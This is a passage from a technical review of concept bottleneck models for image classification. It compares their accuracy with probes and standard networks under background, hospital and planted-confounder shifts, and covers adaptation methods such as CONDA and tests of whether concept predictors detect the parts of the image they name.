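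The post-hoc CBM's 32.0%, the most dramatic result in the table, provides very little evidence about what happens when the concept predictor fails. The error came from the label predictor, which had an incomplete set of concepts and relied on a spurious correlation. The concepts covered nature, colour and texture, and none described a part of a bird. The label predictor gave most weight to land concepts for landbirds and to water concepts for waterbirds, which worked in training. At test time, the label could still have been wrong even if the concept predictor had been right about the water in every photograph.

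MetaShift tests a milder shift, in which the background stops being informative but doesn't point to the wrong answer. In training, cats appear with sofas or beds and dogs with benches or bikes, but in the test set both appear with shelves. All three CBMs beat the probe, by 3 to 10 points. The test set has only 541 images, so the smaller gaps amount to about twenty images. The zero-shot classifier, which wasn't trained on the MetaShift images, lost only one point and did best.

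The accuracy gap between bottlenecks and their baselines is smaller on the usual Waterbirds test set, which contains both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) reported accuracy on the worst of the four groups. A standard network reached 60.0%, while a post-hoc CBM reached 57.9% and a label-free CBM 54.6%, about 2 to 5 points lower. In the fully reversed test of Choi and colleagues, the post-hoc CBM was 17 points behind the probe on the worse of the two classes.

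The bottleneck lowered accuracy much more on Pawrious, a set of generated dog pictures that Eisenberg and colleagues made. In the training data, 90% of companion dogs stand on snow and 90% of working dogs stand in jungle. Worst-group accuracy was 75.6% for the standard network, 46.7% for the label-free CBM and 19.3% for the post-hoc CBM. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that a single list of concepts for the whole image can include "snow" alongside the dog's features, and the label predictor can use it.

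Their remedy is to cut the image into regions, score the concepts in each region, and learn how much weight to give each region. This raised worst-group accuracy to 72.0% on Waterbirds and 87.4% on Pawrious. The model still used the background somewhat, since keeping only the regions that showed the bird raised worst-group accuracy from 70.5% to 78.1% on 1,000 Waterbirds images. Two training methods without concepts, designed to resist spurious correlations, reached 86.0% and 92.9% on Waterbirds, so they are better choices than a CBM when only accuracy matters.

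### New hospitals and new equipment

Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph node tissue, which the model classifies as cancerous or not. Choi and colleagues trained on images from three hospitals and tested on images from another with different staining and equipment. Accuracy hardly changed, and the post-hoc CBM and the probe gained a little.

This result does not show that the bottleneck is robust, for two reasons. First, the new hospital's images may be easier, which could hide a loss in the other classifiers. The zero-shot classifier, which was not trained on data from any of the hospitals, did 7 points better at the new one. Second, the result depends on the foundation model. The table uses BiomedCLIP, which was trained on many kinds of medical image. With MedCLIP, which was trained on chest X-rays, the probe fell from 79.9% to 68.4%, the post-hoc CBM from 76.9% to 67.4% and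 the label-free CBM from 79.2% to 66.3%. The choice of foundation model made more difference than the choice between a bottleneck and a probe.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that when ordinary networks read chest X-rays from a new institution, the drop in performance depended more on the pair of datasets than on the network. The networks typically still caught most cases of disease but raised more false alarms. Medical CBMs only partly follow this pattern. In *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, He, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained CBMs to sort white blood cells into five types using 11 concepts, and tested them on two other collections with different stains and devices. They also trained CBMs to classify skin disease using 22 concepts, and tested them on a collection with more varied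 skin tones and rarer diseases. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two image networks.

| Test data | VGG16 | ResNet34 |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, original collection | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Blood cells, Scirep | 84.1 | 80.3 |
| Blood cells, RaabinWBC | 75.1 | 37.4 |
| Skin, original collection | 75.3 | 77.7 |
| Skin, new collection | 65.7 | 62.9 |

Two models that were equally accurate on the original blood cells differed by 38 percentage points in accuracy on RaabinWBC, so accuracy at the original site did not predict accuracy at the new one. An extra training loss based on clinical knowledge, proposed for this problem, raised the VGG16 model's accuracy to 77.2% but lowered the ResNet34 model's to 16.7%, below the 20% expected from random guessing.

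Some of this comes from the concepts. Cytoplasm, the material around a cell's nucleus, looks mostly blue in the original collection and pink in RaabinWBC because the laboratories stain their samples differently. A concept predictor that outputs pink is right about the image, but the colour now reflects the laboratory's staining instead of the cell. The predictor gets other concepts wrong. For example, it scores "no granules" too low for monocytes, one of the five cell types. He and colleagues did not include a classifier without concepts in their comparison, so their results show that medical CBMs can fail badly at a new site but not that the bottleneck causes the failure.

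Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, did make that comparison, under a harsher shift. They built ten datasets in which all training images with one diagnosis came from one group and all those with the other diagnosis came from another. The groups differed in hospital, sex, age, race or a similar factor. The test images reversed this pairing, as in Choi and colleagues' Waterbirds. The figures below are average accuracies in per cent, first with the training pairing and then with the reversed one.

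| Model | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | 96.7 → 17.0 | 95.6 → 47.6 |
| Linear probe | 95.2 → 30.7 | 91.9 → 52.1 |
| Post-hoc CBM, residual | 95.2 → 30.6 | 92.2 → 52.0 |
| LaBo | 93.5 → 34.8 | 89.9 → 51.4 |
| Network trained on concept data, no bottleneck | 86.9 → 55.1 | 88.9 → 59.1 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 → 58.8 | 86.0 → 70.5 |

KnoBo is their own CBM. A language model used medical articles to propose 150 concepts, phrased as questions such as "Is there lung collapse?" For X-rays, a second language model labelled which concepts each doctor's report in a separate collection implied, and these labels were used to train the concept predictors. The concept predictors were therefore not trained on the misleading pairing. A penalty also pushed the label predictor's weights to be positive or negative as medical knowledge would suggest.

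LaBo, an earlier CBM, uses the misleading training data to help pick its concepts. When the shift was in which hospital took the skin images, LaBo's accuracy fell from 100% to 8.6%, the linear probe's from 100% to 27.1%, and KnoBo's from 88.2% to 77.5%. So a strict bottleneck can do much worse or much better than a probe under the same shift, depending on where its concepts come from.

The residual post-hoc CBM used KnoBo's concepts but added a bypass, and it scored almost the same as the probe. That fits the idea that a bypass lets the model use the spurious correlation again, although this model also scored its concepts in a different and probably worse way. The network without a bottleneck, which was trained on the same concept data as KnoBo, is a more informative comparison. It came within 4 points of KnoBo on reversed X-rays, so most of the gain there came from the additional medical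 data. On skin lesions the gap was 11 points, and the bottleneck itself seems to have contributed more. When the data had no misleading pairing, KnoBo trailed the probe by less than a point on X-rays and by almost 5 points on skin lesions.

### Adapting to test images without labels

A hospital that installs a model usually has plenty of its own images but few labels for them. Choi and colleagues designed CONDA (concept-based dynamic adaptation) for this situation. It changes the CBM during use, without the original training data. CONDA applies four steps to each batch of 32 to 512 images, and the last three address Choi and colleagues' three failure modes in turn.

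1. **Pseudo-labels.** The zero-shot classifier and the linear probe both label each image $x_i$, and CONDA keeps the more confident answer, $\tilde{y}_i$, as a stand-in for the true label.

2. **Concept-score alignment.** For each class $y$, the developer has stored the mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $\Sigma_y$ of the concept scores in training. The distance of an image's scores from that class is $D_y(\hat{c}) = (\hat{c} - \mu_y)^\top \Sigma_y^{-1} (\hat{c} - \mu_y)$. CONDA adjusts the concept directions $V$ to minimise

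$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{D_{\tilde{y}_i}(\hat{c}_i)}{\bar{D}_{\text{other}}(\hat{c}_i)} + \lambda_1 \lVert V - V_0 \rVert_F^2,$$

   where $\bar{D}_{\text{other}}$ is the average distance from all other classes and $V_0$ holds the original directions. The first term pulls the scores towards those typical of the pseudo-label's class, and the second keeps the directions from drifting too far from their original meanings.

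3. **Label-predictor adaptation.** With $V$ fixed, CONDA adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_2 R(W),$$

   where $p$ is the CBM's predicted probability and $R(W)$ is the average of $0.99|w| + 0.01w^2$ over all weights. This penalty pushes most weights to zero, so that each label depends on few concepts.

4. **Residual concepts.** CONDA adds a few new directions, typically five, with their own weights. It fits them with the same log-probability term, plus $\lambda_3 S - \lambda_4 H$. Here $S$ measures how similar the new directions are to each other and to the old ones, and $H$ is the average score of the images that score highest on each new direction. A high $H$ is meant to make the new concept coherent enough for a person to recognise.

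The adapted CBM then labels the same batch, and the next batch starts from the adapted values.

Each step helped most under the kind of shift where the theory predicts it should. Alignment produced most of the gain on corrupted images and on Camelyon17, and on corrupted images it did better alone than all the steps together. When the background changed, adapting only the label predictor did about as well as the full method or better, and alignment alone helped little. When $\lambda_1$ was too small, alignment alone reduced accuracy on the worse Waterbirds class almost to zero. The residual concepts added only 0.6 points on MetaShift and 0.4 on noisy CIFAR-10.

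This table shows accuracy on the shifted data before and after adaptation, next to the two classifiers that supply the pseudo-labels.

| Shifted data | Zero-shot | Probe | Post-hoc CBM | Label-free CBM | Learned-concept CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.7 | 84.1 | 82.6 → 84.4 | 81.2 → 84.6 | 89.8 → 85.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.9 | 55.3 | 51.5 → 53.9 | 52.2 → 54.8 | 72.3 → 70.8 |
| Waterbirds | 61.1 | 54.1 | 32.0 → 60.7 | 46.2 → 62.7 | 45.0 → 61.1 |
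| MetaShift | 94.7 | 80.4 | 84.5 → 93.7 | 83.7 → 93.9 | 90.5 → 93.8 |
| Camelyon17 | 84.6 | 93.7 | 89.7 → 91.2 | 91.8 → 93.2 | 95.0 → 92.5 |

### How much of the gain is borrowed

The largest gain, from 32.0% to 60.7% on Waterbirds, brought the post-hoc CBM to just below the zero-shot classifier's 61.1%. On most datasets, CBMs whose accuracies were far apart before adaptation ended up close to each other and to the better of the two classifiers that supplied the pseudo-labels. On MetaShift, for instance, the spread among the three CBMs shrank from 7 points to 0.2. The exception is CIFAR-100, where the learned-concept CBM stayed 15 points above the probe.

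Choi and colleagues replaced the pseudo-labels with the correct labels to find the best result CONDA could achieve. The post-hoc CBM then scored 97.3% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, compared with 66.0% on clean images before adaptation. CONDA adapts to a batch and then labels that same batch, so the model probably scored higher on the corrupted images by reproducing the labels it had just received. Accuracy on Waterbirds with the correct labels was 95.4%. CONDA can evidently fit whatever labels it gets, so its accuracy depends largely on the pseudo-labels.

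This also explains why adaptation sometimes lowered accuracy. The learned-concept CBM was already more accurate than the zero-shot classifier and the probe on corrupted CIFAR-10, corrupted CIFAR-100 and Camelyon17, and adaptation made it worse on all three. Under the strongest Gaussian noise on MetaShift images, the post-hoc CBM had 89.0% accuracy without adaptation, against 83.5% for the probe and 70.5% for the zero-shot classifier. Alignment and label-predictor adaptation together reduced it to 67.6%. A user without labels cannot directly tell which situation applies. Better pseudo-labels help. Choosing them by a vote among similar images raised the post-hoc CBM from 84.4% to 90.1% on corrupted CIFAR-10, but only from 60.7% to 62.8% on Waterbirds.

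If the zero-shot classifier is about as accurate, the reason to keep an adapted CBM is its concept-based explanation. On Waterbirds, three of the five residual concepts were automatically captioned "feathers", "wings" and "beak", which the original set had lacked. Choi and colleagues liken this to a person stepping in to correct the model. But land concepts also began to count in favour of "waterbird". This association fits the reversed photographs, but it is just as spurious as the original rule and would lead to errors again if the backgrounds went back to normal.

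He and colleagues propose a repair that needs only four or eight labeled images per class from the new site, with no retraining and no dependence on another classifier. It flags a concept for a class when the new images' scores spread much more widely around the original mean than the original scores did. If a concept is flagged for more than half of the classes, the method sets it to zero everywhere. Otherwise, it doubles the score of a flagged concept that is normally present in the class. With four images per class, this raised the ResNet34 model on RaabinWBC from 37.4% to 55.0%, but eight images per class gave only 50.9%.

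Ordinary fine-tuning on the same four images per class did much better there, at 75.7%. However, it reduced accuracy on the original blood cells from 99.8% to 63.0%, whereas the repair left it unchanged. This loss matters if one model has to serve both sites, but a hospital could keep both the original and the fine-tuned model. On the skin images, the repair with four images per class did slightly better than fine-tuning with eight for the VGG16 model, 70.3% against 69.7%. The repair doesn't make the concept predictions more accurate in either case. Zeroing "pink cytoplasm" stops a misleading concept from affecting the label, but it leaves the model with fewer concepts to use.

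## Models trained on misleading backgrounds and colours

A new hospital differs from the one that supplied the training data in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference made a model fail there. Some researchers instead arrange the training data so that an irrelevant feature, such as the background or the patient's sex, predicts the label, then break or reverse that link in the test data. Because they know which feature they chose, they can work out which part of the model came to depend on it.

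### TravelingBirds

Koh and colleagues cut the birds in CUB out of their photographs and pasted them onto scenes from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of location. They gave each of the 200 species its own randomly chosen type of location. Black-billed cuckoos, for example, appeared on forest paths in training and in coffee shops in the test.

| Model (2020) | Task error, ordinary CUB | Task error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
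|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.175 | 0.627 | none |
| Joint CBM | 0.199 | 0.482 | 0.069 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.243 | 0.496 | 0.072 |
| Independent CBM | 0.240 | 0.482 | 0.072 |

The standard network had the lowest error on ordinary photographs and the highest on TravelingBirds, where the CBMs made 13 to 15 fewer mistakes per hundred birds. But the CBMs still mislabeled nearly half of the birds in TravelingBirds, at least twice the error rate of the same kinds of CBM on ordinary photographs.

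The independent CBM's label predictor learned only from the recorded concepts, so it could not have learned the backgrounds. Each species has its own profile of recorded concepts, so the label predictor should label nearly every bird correctly when it receives the true concepts. Nearly all of the 48% error must then come from the concept predictor, and an oracle should be able to remove most of it.

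A concept error of 0.07 is more serious than it sounds. Only about a fifth of the recorded values are "present", so a predictor that always answered "absent" would have an error of about 0.2. The CBMs' concept error was about 0.03 on ordinary photographs, so the misleading backgrounds removed roughly a quarter of the concept predictor's advantage over always answering "absent".

Some of the loss probably does not come from the link planted in the training data. In *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (2025), strict CBMs were trained on ordinary CUB photographs, in which nobody had deliberately paired species with backgrounds. Their accuracy still fell from 73–74% to 56–59% when the birds appeared on random new backgrounds.

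### Why shared concepts help

Koh and colleagues attribute the bottlenecks' advantage to the fact that species share concepts, which weakens the link between a concept and any one background. If there are $n$ equally common species and $m$ of them have a concept, the correlation between the concept and any one of their backgrounds is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{(n-1)\,m}}.$$

The correlation is 1 for the species itself ($m = 1$), 0.31 for a concept that 10 of the 200 species share (the minimum in CUB), and 0.12 for one that 50 species share. Any single background is therefore weak evidence that a bird has black wings, whereas the wings themselves are visible in most of the photographs.

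The protection is only partial, because the backgrounds together still predict the concept perfectly. A network with enough capacity can memorize the 50 types of place that go with black wings, and the rise in concept error suggests that the 2020 networks did some of this. With two classes, the protection can disappear. Setting $n = 2$ and $m = 1$ gives a correlation of 1, so a concept that perfectly separates landbirds from waterbirds correlates with the background as strongly as the label does.

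Koh and colleagues called TravelingBirds a toy experiment and said it shows that bottlenecks can be more robust when the misleading cue correlates more strongly with the label than with the concepts. Whether that condition holds depends on the choice of concepts and on the shift.

### Coloured digits

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* tests a case where the misleading cue is itself a concept, unlike the backgrounds in TravelingBirds. The models judge whether a handwritten digit is odd or even using two concepts, the digit and its colour. In training, all odd digits are green and all even digits are red or blue. The test set swaps these colours, so a model that relies on colour alone gets every answer wrong.

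An ordinary CBM connects both colour and digit concepts to the label. Suppose a linear label predictor has learned to add 3 points towards "odd" for green and subtract 2 for the digit 4. It gives a green 4 a score of +1 and classifies it as odd, even when an expert has confirmed that the digit is a 4. Correcting the colour doesn't help either, because the model already predicted it correctly.

The causally reliable model instead restricts which concepts can affect the label. A search algorithm first finds a graph of links among the digit, the colour and the label that fits the training data. This graph links colour to label because the two are correlated in that data. A language model then reviews the links whose direction the data don't determine. For each link, it is given relevant documents and answers ten times whether changing one variable would change the other, and the most frequent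 answer is used. This step removes the link from colour to label. In the example above, only the −2 for the digit remains, and the causally reliable model answers "even".

When the colours were random in both training and test, all the models scored between 91% and 94%. On the reversed colours, every model failed without correction, including the causal one. Removing the link between colour and label does not stop the concept predictor from using colour to predict the digit, so it can misclassify a green 4 as an odd digit. Correcting the colour made no difference to any model, but when an oracle supplied the correct digit, the causal model reached about 90%, the largest improvement of any model. The graph therefore helped little until the digit was corrected.

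Even 90% is lower than it should be, since knowing the digit is enough to tell whether it is odd. The likely cause is that information from the image bypasses the concepts. The causal model multiplies each concept by a weight that it computes from each image, and an unfamiliar combination of digit and colour can distort that weight. The paper acknowledges that the image-processing part may fail on shifted data and affect everything after it.

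It is also unclear how well the method would work with more concepts. The paper tested the graph-building steps on larger problems with known answers. On a network of 17 links between molecules in human cells, the language model cut the number of wrong links from 17 to 7. On a weather-forecasting network with 66 links, it left all 22 errors in place. One wrong link from a misleading concept to the label would be enough for the cue to affect predictions again.

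### Deleting a misleading concept

A developer could delete a misleading concept that has a name, but doing so can severely reduce accuracy. In an example from *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), beds mostly appeared with cats in the training photographs, and they appeared with dogs in the test photographs. Setting the concept "cat" to zero reduced a linear CBM's accuracy on beds to 0%, because the label predictor had relied so heavily on cats.

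In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to delete concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task. For a post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, the deletions lowered accuracy on the worst group of images from 25.8% to 13.9%. Retraining the label predictor on the same biased data raised it only to 33.2%. The retrained model no longer had the concepts "beach", "harbor" and "lake", but it now used "water".

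Their own method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to find the training images that go against the bias. It works as follows.

1. The original model scores each training image for the deleted concepts. Call these scores $v_i$ and the image's label $y_i$.
2. A classifier learns to tell the real pairs $(v_i, y_i)$ from pairs with randomly shuffled labels. Shuffling breaks the link between background and label.
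3. Each image gets the weight $u_i = \eta_i / (1 - \eta_i)$, where $\eta_i$ is the classifier's probability that the pair came from the shuffled data.
4. CBDebug blends pictures of the deleted concepts into some of the low-weight images, and retrains the model on the weighted data.

If $\eta$ is 0.2 for a waterbird on water, which is typical of the real data, its weight is 0.25. A waterbird on land looks more like a shuffled pair, and with $\eta = 0.8$ it gets a weight of 4, sixteen times as large.

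CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy to 51.9%, and using its weights without the blended images gave 55.6%. The standard deviation was about 16 points, so that difference means little. On photographs of faces, where a language model chose which concepts to delete, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, while deletion alone gave 6.5%. The method needs some training images that break the false link, and the strictest planted tests, such as TravelingBirds and the coloured digits, have none.

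### Shortcuts through unknown concepts

A false cue can also enter through a bypass. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, wanted a model that ignores false cues but still uses relevant information that no expert had listed. Their motivating example is an unusually shaped windpipe, a sign of chronic lung disease that most clinicians would not list but that proved useful in an earlier model. They write $C$ for the known concepts, $U$ for the unknown ones and $S$ for the shortcut, or false cue.

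Wang and colleagues' first design adds a residual route. They train a CBM on the known concepts, then train a second network on the image to predict the CBM's errors. The final prediction is the sum of the two outputs. For linear models, they prove that this design does not use the shortcut, even if $S$ matches $C$ perfectly in training, as long as $S$ is unrelated to $U$.

If $S$ and $U$ are correlated, the residual route can let the shortcut back in. Suppose that the true rule is $Y = C + U$, that $S = C$ throughout training, and that $U$ tends to be half as large as $C$. The CBM cannot see $U$, so it compensates by predicting $1.5C$. The remainder is $U - 0.5C$. Because $S$ and $C$ are identical in training, the second network can fit this just as well with $U - 0.5S$. The sum is then

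$$\hat{Y} = 1.5C + U - 0.5S,$$

which is exactly right in training. Once $S$ no longer equals $C$, the prediction is off by $0.5(C - S)$.

The alternative design trains both routes together and makes the image route more expensive. If $\theta_c$ are the weights on the known concepts and $\theta_x$ the weights on the other image features, it adds a multiple of

$$\lVert\theta_x\rVert_1 + \sqrt{\lVert\theta_x\rVert_1^2 + \lVert\theta_c\rVert_2^2}$$

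to the training loss. One unit of weight on a known concept, with nothing else, costs 1. The same weight on an image feature costs 2. When a concept and a shortcut predict the label equally well, the model therefore prefers the concept. An unknown concept can still justify its cost by making the predictions more accurate. Wang and colleagues set the penalty as high as they could without making the model measurably worse than a standard network on data that still contained the shortcut.

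Both designs were tested on CUB bird photographs, with the amount of image noise as the shortcut. The noise depended on the bird's concepts, so some species had grainier pictures than others. The concept predictor was trained on separate images in which noise had no link to species. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Shortcut present | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.7 | 55.8 |
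| Strict CBM | 71.6 | 72.8 |
| Concepts and image features, no penalty | 76.0 | 69.7 |
| Residual route | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| Penalized image features | 76.0 | 75.2 |

The standard network lost 20 points of accuracy when the noise disappeared. The strict CBM lost none, but it was 4 points less accurate than the others while the shortcut was present. Adding image features without a penalty made the model rely partly on the shortcut again, and it lost 6 points. The residual route did not lose accuracy, as expected, because the noise followed the known concepts in this test. The test also favoured every model that used concepts, since the concept predictor had not been trained on the false link. When Wang and colleagues trained the concept predictor on biased images too, both of their designs kept their lead until the bias reached its maximum.

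### Planted confounders in medical images

In medicine, a false cue like this is often called a confounder. Wang and colleagues introduced one into chest X-ray data by removing patients until male sex had a correlation of 0.65 with oedema (excess fluid in the lungs). They then varied the correlation in the test data from 1 to −1. All the models became much less accurate as the correlation reversed, although the penalized design did better than the others throughout. The penalty could not exclude the cue completely, because sex still predicted oedema in the training data after the model had taken the concepts into account. The "concepts" in this test were 2,048 unnamed features from a network trained to detect enlarged hearts, so the result is stronger evidence about the two routes than about named concepts.

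The ten reversed datasets of Yang and colleagues do test named concepts. On average, their model KnoBo kept far more accuracy than a standard network, but results varied widely between cues. The table shows percentage accuracy on the reversed data, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Planted cue | Vision transformer | Linear probe | Trained on concept data, no bottleneck | KnoBo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
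| X-ray: sex | 30.9 | 46.7 | 74.3 | 78.6 |
| X-ray: age | 3.2 | 11.4 | 53.8 | 38.8 |
| X-ray: standing or lying down | 2.7 | 17.0 | 39.0 | 45.3 |
| X-ray: race | 48.2 | 71.4 | 76.4 | 79.0 |
| X-ray: source collection | 0.1 | 6.8 | 31.8 | 52.3 |
| Skin: sex | 69.0 | 69.7 | 78.3 | 79.7 |
| Skin: age | 61.3 | 60.7 | 66.0 | 67.7 |
| Skin: part of the body | 38.3 | 37.2 | 50.2 | 58.8 |
| Skin: skin colour | 59.2 | 65.8 | 73.1 | 75.8 |
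| Skin: hospital | 10.0 | 27.1 | 27.9 | 77.5 |

KnoBo scored below chance for age and position, so it still relied on those cues, even though its concept predictors were trained on a separate collection of X-rays. This is possibly because the concepts themselves vary with the cues. Patients who have to lie down for an X-ray are often sicker, and the heart tends to look larger in that position. A correct prediction of "enlarged heart" can therefore still carry information about the patient's position.

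The hospital dataset accounts for most of KnoBo's advantage on skin lesions over the network that used the same concept data without a bottleneck. On the other four skin datasets, KnoBo's average lead is less than 4 points. The evidence that the bottleneck itself helps, rather than the extra medical data, therefore depends heavily on two of the ten cues, the hospital for skin images and the source collection for X-rays.

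When Yang and colleagues tested KnoBo with parts removed, the training of the concept predictors mattered more than the penalty that ties the label predictor to medical knowledge. Their overall score averages accuracy on the planted datasets, in both original and reversed forms, with accuracy on ordinary data. Replacing the trained concept predictors with a model that matches images to text reduced this score from 73.7 to 69.9 on X-rays and from 78.2 to 73.4 on skin lesions. Removing the penalty reduced it by only 2.0 points on X-rays and 0.1 points on skin lesions.

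A more recent approach is to have a doctor draw the graph between concepts and labels. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, used a radiologist's table of which of 11 findings go with which of six labels. Their model reasons from disease to finding. If $y_j = 1$ means that disease $j$ is present, the probability of finding $k$ is

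$$P(c_k = 1 \mid y) = 1 - (1 - \lambda_k) \prod_{j:\,y_j = 1} (1 - \eta_{jk}),$$

where $\eta_{jk}$ is the strength of the link and $\lambda_k$ covers all other causes. If pneumonia produces cloudy patches with strength 0.5, heart failure does so with strength 0.4 and other causes contribute 0.1, a patient with both diseases has patches with probability $1 - 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.73$. Bayes' rule then turns the predicted findings into probabilities for the diseases. A link missing from the radiologist's table stays at zero, however strong the correlation in the training data.

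Rafferty and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with a disease above a random one without it. AUROC was 0.797 with the radiologist's graph, 0.763 when the model learned all the links from data, and 0.736 for a CBM without a causal graph. But the test images came from the same collection as the training images, with no planted confounder, so the experiment doesn't test whether a doctor's graph protects the label predictor from a false cue. It might well do so, but a cue could still mislead the concept predictor, which all three models shared.

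### Where the false cue attaches

The concept labels largely determine whether a cue misleads the concept predictor. On CUB, every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so a background that identifies the species also predicts those labels.

Concept labels recorded separately for each image weaken this link. Suppose half of a set of knee X-rays show arthritis, and a scanner mark appears on exactly those X-rays. Bone spurs appear in 80% of the arthritic knees and 10% of the healthy ones. The mark then predicts arthritis with 100% accuracy but bone spurs with only 85%, so the concept predictor has to use the bone itself to do better. Koh and colleagues expect a bottleneck to help in this situation. Training the concept predictor on other data can weaken the link further, provided the mark is not informative there.

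The label predictor comes to rely on a misleading background or colour when that cue predicts the label well in training and reaches the label predictor, either as a named concept or through a path that bypasses the concepts. Accurate concepts do not prevent this, as *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) also points out.

A developer with concept labels for some shifted images can replace the predicted concepts with the true ones to check whether the background or colour misled the concept predictor. If most of the lost accuracy returns, the predictor was misled. If it doesn't, the developer has to change the model or its training data.

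## Tests of whether concept predictors detect the concepts they name

A CBM trained on CUB typically gets about 95% of concept values right on ordinary photographs. It could do this by detecting wings and beaks, or by recognising the species and returning the concept values stored for that species. Testing on ordinary photographs cannot distinguish these two kinds of model, which fail under different shifts.

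### A predictor that reads concepts off the species

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, describe the second route as a lookup table. If $P(s \mid x)$ is the probability the network gives to species $s$ for image $x$, and $c_{s,j}$ is the recorded value of concept $j$ for that species, the lookup predicts

$$\hat{p}_j(x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, c_{s,j}.$$

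The American goldfinch has a yellow breast, a black cap and black wings. Suppose the network gives "goldfinch" a probability of 0.97 for an ordinary photograph, and none of the other species it considers has a yellow breast. It then predicts "yellow breast" with probability 0.97. If only the breast is changed to white, the cap and wings still match a goldfinch, so the network might give 0.9 to goldfinch and 0.1 to some white-breasted species. It would then predict "yellow breast" at 0.9 and "white breast" at 0.1, when the correct values are 0 and 1.

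Task accuracy holds under this shift because the concept predictor does not respond to it. The label predictor still receives something close to the goldfinch's usual concept profile, so it still outputs "goldfinch".

Another photograph has the opposite result. The yellow breast is in plain view, but leaves hide the cap and wings, and the network puts 0.3 on goldfinch and 0.7 on a brown sparrow. "Yellow breast" falls to 0.3, the other goldfinch concepts fall with it, and the label predictor receives a sparrow's profile. A CBM that works this way is about as robust as the species classifier inside it. (The CBMs of 2020 beat a standard network on TravelingBirds, so their concept predictors were probably not pure lookups.)

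Saralajew and colleagues found that CUB's species-level concept labels agreed with what crowdworkers had recorded for each photograph on about 82% of values. A predictor that reproduced the crowdworkers' answers exactly would therefore be about 82% accurate against the species-level labels. A joint CBM trained on those labels reached 94.8%, so it probably reported some concepts that were typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. Crowdworkers' mistakes may explain part of the gap, although agreement rose only to 84% among the answers they had marked as certain.

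Saralajew and colleagues tested concept detection more directly, using a model that scores each concept from a single image patch 33 pixels wide. They traced each score to its patch and checked whether the patch lay near the right part of the bird. With species-level labels, it did for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which identifies the species well. With labels recorded for each photograph, the figures were 59% for the head, 46% for the body, 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs.

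Limiting the concept predictor to small patches also removed much of the information about species from its scores. A classifier that used only those scores identified 72% of birds when the predictor was a standard network and 43% when it was limited to 33-pixel patches. Concept accuracy fell much less, from 95.8% to 90.4%. The two networks may differ in more than patch size, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much of the drop came from the smaller patches.

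### Covering parts of the image

An earlier set of tests asks whether a concept's score depends on the right region. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, call the smallest set of pixels needed to determine a concept its local region. For "tail colour", that region is the tail. They defined three measures:

- Locality leakage is the largest change in a concept's predicted probability that an adversary can cause by altering only pixels outside its region.
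- Locality intervention is the largest difference between the predictions for two real images that have the same true value of the concept.
- Locality masking compares the change from covering the concept's own region with the change from covering an unrelated concept's region.

The first experiments used drawings of triangles and squares in which the shape at one position gave no information about the shape at another, so the models had no shortcut to learn. All the models reached perfect accuracy, but locality leakage was still at least 0.4 for every model and above 0.9 for networks with seven layers. More varied training data reduced the intervention measure. With half of the available concept combinations in training, it fell to 0.06 on drawings with eight shapes and to 0.14 on both CUB and COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

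The masking results are more relevant to ordinary shifts, since branches and other objects often hide part of a bird. The table gives the average change in a concept's predicted probability.

| Data and model | Own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes, strict CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes, CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes, ProbCBM | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB, strict CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
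| CUB, label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB, CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB, ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO, strict CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO, ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On CUB, for all four kinds of model, covering the tail affected the "tail colour" prediction hardly more than covering another part did. On the drawings, the strict CBM responded to the right region and responded little to the other, yet its locality leakage was 1.0, the maximum. Locality leakage measures the effect of an adversary's best attack, so it does not reliably predict the effect of hiding part of the picture.

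Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs and ProbCBMs, partly because their leakage on the drawings was lower, at 0.72 and 0.64. The masking results make this advice doubtful. On the drawings, masking the wrong region affected both models almost as much as masking the right one, and on CUB, masking any region barely changed their scores.

Saralajew and colleagues found the same insensitivity when they blurred parts of birds. In a CEM, blurring the part that a concept describes lowered the concept's predicted probability by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area did. But the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. The information that changed the label must have bypassed the concept scores, so an expert reading those scores would see almost no sign of what had gone wrong.

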